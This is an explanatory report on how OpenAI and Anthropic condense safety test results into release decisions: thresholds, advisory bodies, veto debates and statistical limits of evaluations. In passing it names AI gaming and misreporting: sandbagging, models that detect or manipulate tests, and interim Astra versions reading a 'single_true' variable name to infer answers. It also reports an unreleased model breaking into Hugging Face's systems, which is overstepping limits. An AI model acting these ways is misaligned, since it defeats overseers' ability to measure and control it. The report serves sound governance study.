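# How AI Companies Condense Safety Test Results into Release Recommendations for Their Leaders

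## The release decision, the documents behind it and the people involved

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases one, its staff test it for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving its users. The tests produce hundreds of results, which someone then has to condense into a release recommendation. This advises the company's leaders to release the model, release it with conditions, test it further or hold it back. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have published policies on how they plan to do this.

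### What the tests measure

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Testing what a model can do is the older and more settled practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, uses biological weapons as its worked example. Testers ask the model for help at five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent. They also check whether it can solve problems in the laboratory work and use outside tools, for instance to order materials online.

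The testers try to find the most the model can do, because a determined attacker would do the same. In this process, called elicitation, they run the model at its highest settings, with the best supporting software they have, and in a version that almost never refuses. A low score can come from a weak model or from weak elicitation, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people will eventually get out of the model.

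Behavioural testing, often called alignment evaluation, examines what a model does when it has room to choose. Red-teamers, who act as adversaries, build situations and requests that might draw the model into deception or some other harmful act. They want to find out how often this happens and under what conditions. A clean result is hard to interpret here too, because the model might notice that it is being tested. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard on misaligned models, because the technology may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

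Tests of behaviour and tests of ability overlap when a model sandbags, meaning that it performs worse in a test than it would in real use. Sandbagging is a fault of behaviour, but it makes ability tests understate what the model can do. OpenAI lists two remedies, which are to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored.

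### Two questions for every release

A recommendation has to settle whether the model has reached a dangerous capability and, if it has, whether the safeguards are enough.

The first of these requires a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the company says stronger protections are needed. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to such harm, one with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known threat, while a Critical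 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it and limiting access to trusted customers. Residual risk is the risk that remains once these safeguards are in place. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it sets no numerical threshold. Its advisers also consider what other companies have already released, because the risk a new model adds depends on whether its dangerous abilities are already available elsewhere.

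Anthropic covers the same topics and also commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI does not list benefits among the factors its advisers weigh when they judge safeguards.

### One model's path to release

Suppose OpenAI has nearly finished a new model, and testers run automated evaluations on it. Each evaluation has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results, and any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of leaders from different parts of the company.

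The SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that might involve outside specialists or a laboratory study. The SAG considers the scores but is not bound by them. OpenAI describes the finding as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including evidence about how sound the tests were.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. Staff use it to describe how severe harm could occur, match each route to harm with the protections against it, report how well those protections work, and assess the residual risk. They are also supposed to note any limitations in the information. Based on both reports, the SAG recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes other conditions. The chief executive or a delegate makes the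 decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it. For a major release, OpenAI then publishes its test results and reasoning, usually in a system card, but reserves the right to redact or summarise them.

Anthropic's process looks similar. Its experts draft a Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects a majority of the board, and Anthropic publishes a redacted version. The important difference is that these reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those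 it has already analysed in public. A release between two Risk Reports is therefore based on the last report and whatever Anthropic has written about the new model.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, presented a finding unusually quickly, the day after the company reached it. OpenAI wrote that, based on internal evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first it had placed at that level. The August announcement describes the finding and the steps that followed from it, but includes no scores or account of who advised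 what.

### Why the evidence has to shrink

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), and its summary of findings takes up about four of them. A chief executive could read the whole report but could not rerun the tests behind it, and must still approve the release, reject it or approve it with conditions.

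Safety test results are hard to condense, both because they are long and because they come in forms with no common unit, such as a score on a set of questions, a biologist's opinion, or the number of hours a red-teamer needed to get past a model's refusal. No formula combines these, so a person has to judge what they show together. Companies also release models more often than they used to. OpenAI says this is why it relies on automated evaluations, and it runs occasional deeper studies to check that they still measure the right thing.

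Condensing can go wrong when evidence is lost on its way to leaders, when it arrives too late to affect the decision, or when someone with more authority overrules the advice. Anthropic (2026) admits to small instances of the first two on its policy page, which lists where the company fell short in the policy's first year, up to October 2024. Some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, and its internal Capability Report disclosed the gap, as it should have. But every later summary also has to keep the caveat, because a leader who hears only that the model is below the threshold won't learn of the gap.

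The same list includes a round of evaluations that finished three days after the policy's three-month deadline. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic says its teams used the extra days to improve the elicitation. In response, it extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. Moving the deadline is harder for a company that has a launch date to meet.

OpenAI's leaders may reject the SAG's recommendation or decide without it. This is not a defect in itself, since advisers can be wrong and someone has to be responsible for the decision. Others can judge whether a particular decision to overrule was reasonable only if they have a record of the advice and the leaders' reply. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the SAG's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information.

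### How the policies have changed

Anthropic keeps a changelog at the end of its policy, and OpenAI dates its first framework to December 2023. The main steps are listed below.

| Date | Document | What was new in the route from test to decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | First version |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | Regular reports to the SAG, with evidence and recommendations |
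| October 2024 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | Capability Reports and Safeguard Reports |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | OpenAI's own Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports; two thresholds, High and Critical |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Risk Reports covering all publicly deployed models |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A written justification for accepting a model's risks, to meet legal requirements |
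| July 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees, no longer for all regular-clearance staff; public notice of redactions |

Over these three years both companies moved away from fixed tests and towards written argument. Anthropic's first policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. In version 2.0 the company asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds, arguing that predefined tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early. Version 3.0 also replaces the list of exact controls that future models would need with a description of the kind of argument a developer should be able to make.

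OpenAI already took safeguards into account before version 2, by testing models again with their safeguards switched on, a method it now calls flawed. Version 2 replaced this second round of scores with an assessment of each safeguard. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with appropriate protections, which can make the change seem larger than it was.

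There are decent reasons for all this, since tests go out of date quickly, but it means that less of the decision is based on numerical results. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, though it conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Relying more on such judgement gives whoever writes up the decision more influence over it.

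Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic promises. The company had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

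OpenAI (2026) presented its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The newer document's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, far below the thousands of deaths in the older framework. In it, OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

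Anthropic's version 3.4 is still in force, and Anthropic (2026) listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's framework is less settled. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cited that incident and the early results on Astra as signs that the company needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.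 As of early December 2026, a version 3 of the Preparedness Framework does not appear to be public.

### What outsiders can read

Companies publish their policies, which record what they promise, and their system cards and redacted Risk Reports, which record what they report about themselves. They publish almost none of their internal recommendations. The SAG's advice on a given model, the full Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, the criticism that Anthropic's staff send to their chief executive with a draft Risk Report, and the papers that go to either board all remain internal.

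A few outsiders have seen more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of Anthropic's August report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

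Press reports and accounts from current and former staff provide further information, but companies often contest them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had assigned that team to compile the evidence and report it to the SAG.

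## Who recommends, who decides and who can reverse the decision

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules on who advises on a release and who can ignore that advice. A panel advises OpenAI's chief executive, who decides. At Anthropic, two people must agree, and in one situation the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must too.

### OpenAI's advisers and their limits

Under an appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or delegate who makes the release decision also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. The company intends the short terms to bring in fresh perspectives and the renewals to preserve experience, but they also mean that any member who wants to stay depends on the chief executive or delegate for reappointment within the year.

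When members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) disagree, the chair makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI does not describe a vote or require the chair to pass a minority's objections to the chief executive. It also states that the SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster", so the group cannot delay a release by withholding its advice.

The SAG does control parts of the inquiry. It approves the threat models, which describe how a particular ability could lead to severe harm, and it can ask for a deep dive. It also makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This could matter a lot for an update to an existing product, since a version outside the framework needs no new Capabilities Report. But because the leaders can act without the SAG, they could presumably release a model before a deep dive has finished, as long as they were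 satisfied that it met OpenAI's other requirements.

OpenAI also advises the SAG to try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. That is sensible advice for any safety team that wants to be heard, but an adviser who thinks the release should stop will find that harder to recommend.

OpenAI's 2023 draft framework assigned the preparedness team to write the reports that the SAG reads, but version 2 doesn't name who writes them. In May 2026 the company still had a Head of Preparedness, and its Frontier Governance Framework listed that person among those who can propose changes to the document. The present arrangement is uncertain because of a later dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the team.

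The board sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this power when it appeared in the 2023 draft, because it gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive. He argued that, in theory, whoever can overrule a decision is the one making it. Whether the board has that control in practice depends on whether directors hear of the decision in time and feel able to use their power.

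The answer also depends on which directors are meant. OpenAI wrote its April 2025 framework as if it had one board. By May 2026, it had placed the Safety and Security Committee within the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of its structure, and given the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. The commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, has its own board, and Bret Taylor chairs both it and the Foundation's board. When the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has also worked on AI safety and standards in government, as a director, Taylor linked the appointment to the committee's work. A director with that background can question a Safeguards Report on its technical merits, which few board members could do, but the appointment adds no new power.

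The chief executive also makes the final decision on most changes to the framework. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which follows the same route as advice on a release. The current rewrite of the framework could alter any of these arrangements, and OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations in the work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

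### Anthropic's two approvers

The experts who draft a Risk Report at Anthropic usually seek criticism from colleagues and trusted outsiders. They may use this criticism to improve the report, but they also send it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who later share it with the board and the Trust. A colleague's objection can therefore reach the company's leaders even if it doesn't persuade the drafters. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is that the SAG may seek opinions from independent experts, which go to the SAG itself.

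The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for any plans to develop or release models. Since both must approve the report, either can in principle block it. Anthropic has no published rule for what happens if they disagree, so the report presumably stays unapproved until they resolve the disagreement.

The RSO's other duties include proposing changes to the policy, making judgement calls on what it means, checking major contracts against it, making sure the work has enough resources, and handling reports that someone has broken the rules. Anthropic does not name the officer in the policy or explain who can appoint or remove them. In October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. A co-founder is much harder to sideline than an adviser on a one-year term, but a chief science officer who is also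 RSO helps lead the research that creates the risk and then judges whether that risk is acceptable.

The board and the Trust normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. Unlike OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's has no clause that lets the board reverse the decision. Directors presumably keep their ordinary authority over the chief executive, and the Trust elects most of them, so they could still force a different decision, but only outside the policy's procedure. They have more control over the policy itself, because the board must approve, in consultation with the Trust, any changes that the chief executive and the RSO propose. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

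All these steps apply to the periodic Risk Report, but Anthropic doesn't spell out the same drafting, criticism and double approval for the separate analysis it publishes when a much more capable model comes out between reports. For many releases, the only formal check in the policy may be the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models. That duty makes it slightly too strong to say, as Mowshowitz does in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the new policy has no gate a model must pass before release.

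### When the argument depends on competitors

Anthropic makes an exception for decisions that rest on marginal risk, the risk one company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Suppose a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks, but a competitor already sells one that is nearly as good at this and has weaker safeguards. The new model may add little risk even if the total risk from such models is high. An argument for release on these grounds may well be correct in a given case, but several companies can make it at once, each citing the others' models, while the total risk keeps rising.

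If Anthropic finds high industry-wide risk and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, its Risk Report must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much that comparison affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and push for regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report.

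Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describe the approval rule more loosely in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They write that it applies when a decision is partly based on marginal risk. The difference matters because a company can rely quite heavily on an argument and still maintain that it wasn't a major factor. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether it was. Questions of interpretation normally go to the RSO, so one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough may get to decide whether anyone else has to approve. The board and the Trust would see the report in any case and could dispute the classification, but only after the decision.

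The rule's history helps explain why it exists. Williams and Freund recount that, in its first policy, Anthropic said it might loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover cases where any developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think that going ahead under such a clause would have given the company a reason to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Asking for approval from people further from the launch is one way to counter that temptation.

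OpenAI handles the same problem by setting conditions on the decision, without naming an extra approver. It may lower its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. This sets a minimum level of protection, although a low one if the other developer has almost no safeguards. Anthropic's approval rule sets no comparable minimum, but the company separately commits to maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do.

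I would expect either approach to work better with the other added to it.

 Conditions restrict what the deciders may conclude, and extra approvers make it harder for them to persuade themselves that they have met the conditions.

### The two companies compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, normally | Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Staff; version 2 names no team | Subject-matter experts | Subject-matter experts |
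| Who advises or criticises | The SAG | Colleagues, usually also outsiders | Colleagues, usually also outsiders |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive, RSO, board and Trust |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | No one named in the policy | No one named in the policy |
| Who approves changes to the policy | Chief executive or a delegate, on the SAG's advice | The board, in consultation with the Trust | The board, in consultation with the Trust |

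These two companies don't represent the whole industry. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features these policies tend to share, but stresses that each policy takes its own approach.

### Should safety advisers have a veto?

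The 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework already left the final decision to the company's leaders, and some readers objected at once. Akash's commentary *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* proposed giving both the SAG's chair and the head of the preparedness team a veto over development and release. Akash argued that if the chief executive believes a model is safe but the SAG's chair sees an unacceptable chance of catastrophe, their disagreement is itself a good reason not to release it.

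Mowshowitz also worried that the draft treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt in the same way. Under the current rules, too, the chief executive can override advice to hold a model back as easily as advice to release it. A company that wrongly delays a model loses time and money but can still release it later, while a company that wrongly releases one may be unable to undo the harm. This is a good reason to require more people to agree to a release than to a delay.

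Giving advisers a veto might also make their advice franker. Without one, an adviser who expects to lose an argument with the chief executive has reason to ask for something smaller, such as more monitoring, and keep some influence over the next release. The adviser may sincerely decide that a modest request is the most useful one, and the written recommendation will then look like agreement. OpenAI's appointment rules make this more likely, but outsiders can't tell how often it happens because the company doesn't publish its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

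One reader replied to Akash that adding a veto to a post changes who gets appointed to it. A chief executive who has to give someone the power to stop a launch might choose a more compliant person, who never uses it. The reader would rather have an adviser who spots problems and has to persuade people than one who could block a release but notices nothing wrong. This argument is plausible if the chief executive makes the appointment, but much weaker if the board does.

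Anthropic's experience suggests another objection. Under its earlier policies, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, the company justified version 3.0 partly by saying that this gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers it an advantage that a Risk Report cannot block anything, because the people writing it are then more likely to be honest and complete. A veto could create similar pressure on the people who write the findings. But the objection is strongest against automatic triggers, because a person with a veto can acknowledge a bad result and still approve the release, with reasons.

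The remaining case for a purely advisory body is that it is quick and makes clear who is responsible. Speed matters most in an emergency, when a company may need to restrict a model within hours, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. A veto over releases wouldn't delay that, because nobody would need permission to restrict a model. It would delay launches, which is a real drawback for a company that releases a new model every couple of months. Responsibility is a more serious concern. If four people or bodies must approve a release, each may rely on the others' judgement, and after a failure it is harder to establish who should have known better.

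Anthropic requires approval from both the chief executive and the RSO, which is already close to a veto for the RSO. However, this is a check by one senior colleague on another, and as Yoav Tzfati points out in a comment relayed by Mowshowitz, the two can decide whatever they want regardless of the reports' conclusions. Mowshowitz would require approval from the chief executive, the RSO, the board and the Trust for any substantial increase in capabilities, and would also like some of the technical staff to have a veto.

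Williams and Freund, who came to view version 3.0 more favourably as they studied it, make the more modest suggestion that Anthropic could have required its board to sign off on any model above a certain capability level. They think this would burden the company relatively little and make it meaningfully more accountable. This seems the better proposal. It largely avoids the appointment problem, because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and it reserves the slower process for the models where a mistake would be worst. It also doesn't depend on anyone admitting that marginal risk played a major role. Its main weakness is that directors would rely on what the executives chose to show them.

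Banks, which have dealt with this problem for longer, commonly separate the business units that take risks from a risk team that challenges them, and have internal auditors check both and report to the board. The separation matters because people are poor judges of whether their own controls work. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy describes such an audit team for model safety. At OpenAI, the SAG advises on releases and also oversees whether the company follows the framework. At Anthropic, the RSO approves decisions, interprets the policy and oversees how the company carries it out.

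Anthropic has some safeguards against the conflict this creates. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO must go to at least one board member. The board receives quarterly updates on such reports. Roughly once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. That review covers only procedure, so it could establish that the chief executive and the RSO both approved a Risk Report, but not whether they were right to.

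## Deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous capability

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) must reduce the long list of test results in a Capabilities Report to one finding for each area of risk: the model has crossed the capability threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a deep dive.

OpenAI's rules are sensibly stricter about clearing a model than about finding that it has reached a dangerous capability. The SAG may clear a model if the automated tests "did not cross their indicative thresholds", but it doesn't have to. OpenAI sets no such condition for the opposite finding, so a worrying report from an expert red-teamer could be enough, whatever the scores. OpenAI doesn't say whether the SAG can clear a model that scored above an indicative threshold, though presumably it could if a deep dive contradicted the scores.

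Deep dives are necessary because automated tests only measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. A quiz about laboratory mistakes is quick to run on every new model, but OpenAI wants to know whether a person with the model's help would get further in a real laboratory. Testing that directly takes far longer, because OpenAI has to recruit people, give some of them the model and watch them work. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) formally finds that it has.

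### Where the indicative thresholds come from

The High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, so OpenAI needs to test its models on whatever holds novices back. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company reasons that one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge gained by doing the work. It ran four tests of this skill on Astra and based the tests' thresholds on how well human experts do.

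| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% (roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
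| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, but a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer, and an attacker may find a way around it. OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as correct. This moves Astra from well below the threshold to well above it on the tacit knowledge test. The percentages imply 38 correct answers out of 60, plus 16 that Astra refused or answered only in part. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of the total in its own tests. Its method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra passes the threshold under both methods, but the choice of method could decide a closer case.

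Astra scored above three of the four thresholds, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests are now too easy to be informative. It decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution. OpenAI calls this finding a "holistic judgment" because it has no published rule that three out of four is enough. The SAG has to decide how much weight to give each result.

Some test results provide very little evidence of a model's capability. In an older test of protein binding, OpenAI gave Astra five candidate proteins without revealing how many would bind to the target. Some interim versions of Astra inferred that only one would from a variable name containing "single_true" in the test environment. Astra itself scored 0%, while its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. OpenAI has since retired the test.

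The cutoff scores are even less certain for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns whether a model could help an expert design a new pathogen. OpenAI chose the cutoffs for its three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes choosing them as difficult. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four tests now in use. It scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600 on predicting which variants of a viral shell would assemble properly. Its best version scored 0.45 against a cutoff of 0.75 on predicting how well bat coronaviruses would enter cells. Both results are "below threshold", though the first was much closer to its cutoff.

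### What "below threshold" can hide

The phrase "below the threshold" can describe a wide range of results. Suppose a hypothetical Model X gets 52 of 100 questions right on a test with an indicative threshold of 60. Its testers can truthfully report that it scored below the threshold.

However, the 100 questions are only a sample of those the testers could have asked, and a different 100 would have produced a somewhat different score. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

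52% ± 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 100) ≈ 52% ± 10 percentage points

The interval runs from about 42 to 62, which includes the threshold of 60, so the testers can't rule out that Model X's true ability is at or slightly above the threshold. They would need about 150 questions, with the same share of correct answers, to bring the top of the interval down to 60.

The testers then set Model X a harder task, such as breaking into a simulated company network from start to finish, and it fails all 20 attempts. These failures rule out only true success rates above about 14%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches that level.

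Even a low success rate could be dangerous, because attackers can keep trying. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts in a test, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once if an attacker gives it 50 attempts. To rule out success rates above 1%, testers would need to see about 300 attempts without a success, which is expensive when a single attempt can last more than a day.

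Weak elicitation makes both figures too low, and neither calculation accounts for it. The interval of 42 to 62 covers only the uncertainty from the testers' choice of questions. It applies to attackers only if they get no more out of the model than the testers did. If better tools and prompts had added ten points, Model X would have scored 62 and been reported as "above threshold". The 14% limit likewise applies only to the testers' set-up. The true success rate might be far higher with better tools, and the 20 failures would not be evidence against that.

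This is why OpenAI treats a score as a lower bound on ability. Mowshowitz made the same point about the 2023 draft in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, arguing that companies need to set their thresholds to allow for the fact that no small team can draw out everything the internet will find after release. OpenAI adjusts its testing effort to the access attackers will have. For example, if it plans to release the weights (the numbers that make up the model), it may train the model further on dangerous tasks, because attackers could then do so too. It also promises to reassess its tests as elicitation improves, and its Frontier Governance Framework refers to "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI doesn't publish the size of those margins, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 52 would be far enough below a threshold of 60.

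### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

A high score is ambiguous too. OpenAI explains in the same framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. For example, a model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to help a novice much in a laboratory, but one that answers them well might still be a poor coach, or the novice might fail for reasons the questions don't cover. As models improve, their scores become too high to rule out the danger long before anyone can show that it is real.

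OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. In July 2025, it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, High in biology and chemistry. It conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, gave Fortune (2025) the same explanation. The rating activated extra safeguards, including refusals and a system that flags suspicious requests for expert review.

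OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology, but the newsletter ailabwatch pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent* that it performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. The different ratings aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a panel can reasonably become less willing to rely on the same evidence, particularly for a model that can act as well as answer questions. But someone who saw only the ratings would probably conclude that ChatGPT agent was much more capable in biology than o3.

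OpenAI used almost the same wording for gpt-5-thinking, and Astra's High rating in biology was still precautionary more than a year later. OpenAI notes that further laboratory studies may change the rating. Throughout that time, the company has treated its models as if they had crossed the threshold without establishing whether they had. This is a reasonable way to manage a danger because the safeguards are in place either way, but leaders can learn little from the rating about how dangerous the models are.

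Precaution has greater consequences at the Critical threshold, where OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to resolve the question when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A little over three weeks later, it concluded that Astra meets the threshold.

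The automated scores weren't enough to determine whether Astra had reached a dangerous capability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Astra probably relied partly on memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had been disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

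OpenAI also had its own experts test Astra's ability to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it gained full control of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

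The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One part of OpenAI's definition of Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". A strict reader could have argued that a browser and an operating system do not count as "many". OpenAI took the more cautious view, which seems right, because a model that can break a current browser in under two days without expert help is dangerous even if it can't break everything else.

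When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, it held its judgement about the model's biological abilities "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

A company can sometimes compare a new model with an old one instead of deciding from scratch whether the new one has reached a dangerous capability. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable existing model. OpenAI similarly expects that most models it derives from one below its High threshold will need no extra safety measures. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the finding about the old model carries over to the new one.

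### When the tests become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. A saturated test also can't show that a model is still below a threshold. Anthropic has had this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. According to the online notes *Autonomy Threat Models*, a model reaches this threshold under version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy if it can substitute for the company's research staff or double the pace of progress.

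By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of the relevant tests. METR reviewed that month's Risk Report and found that the company's conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One of them never directly answered the key question, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

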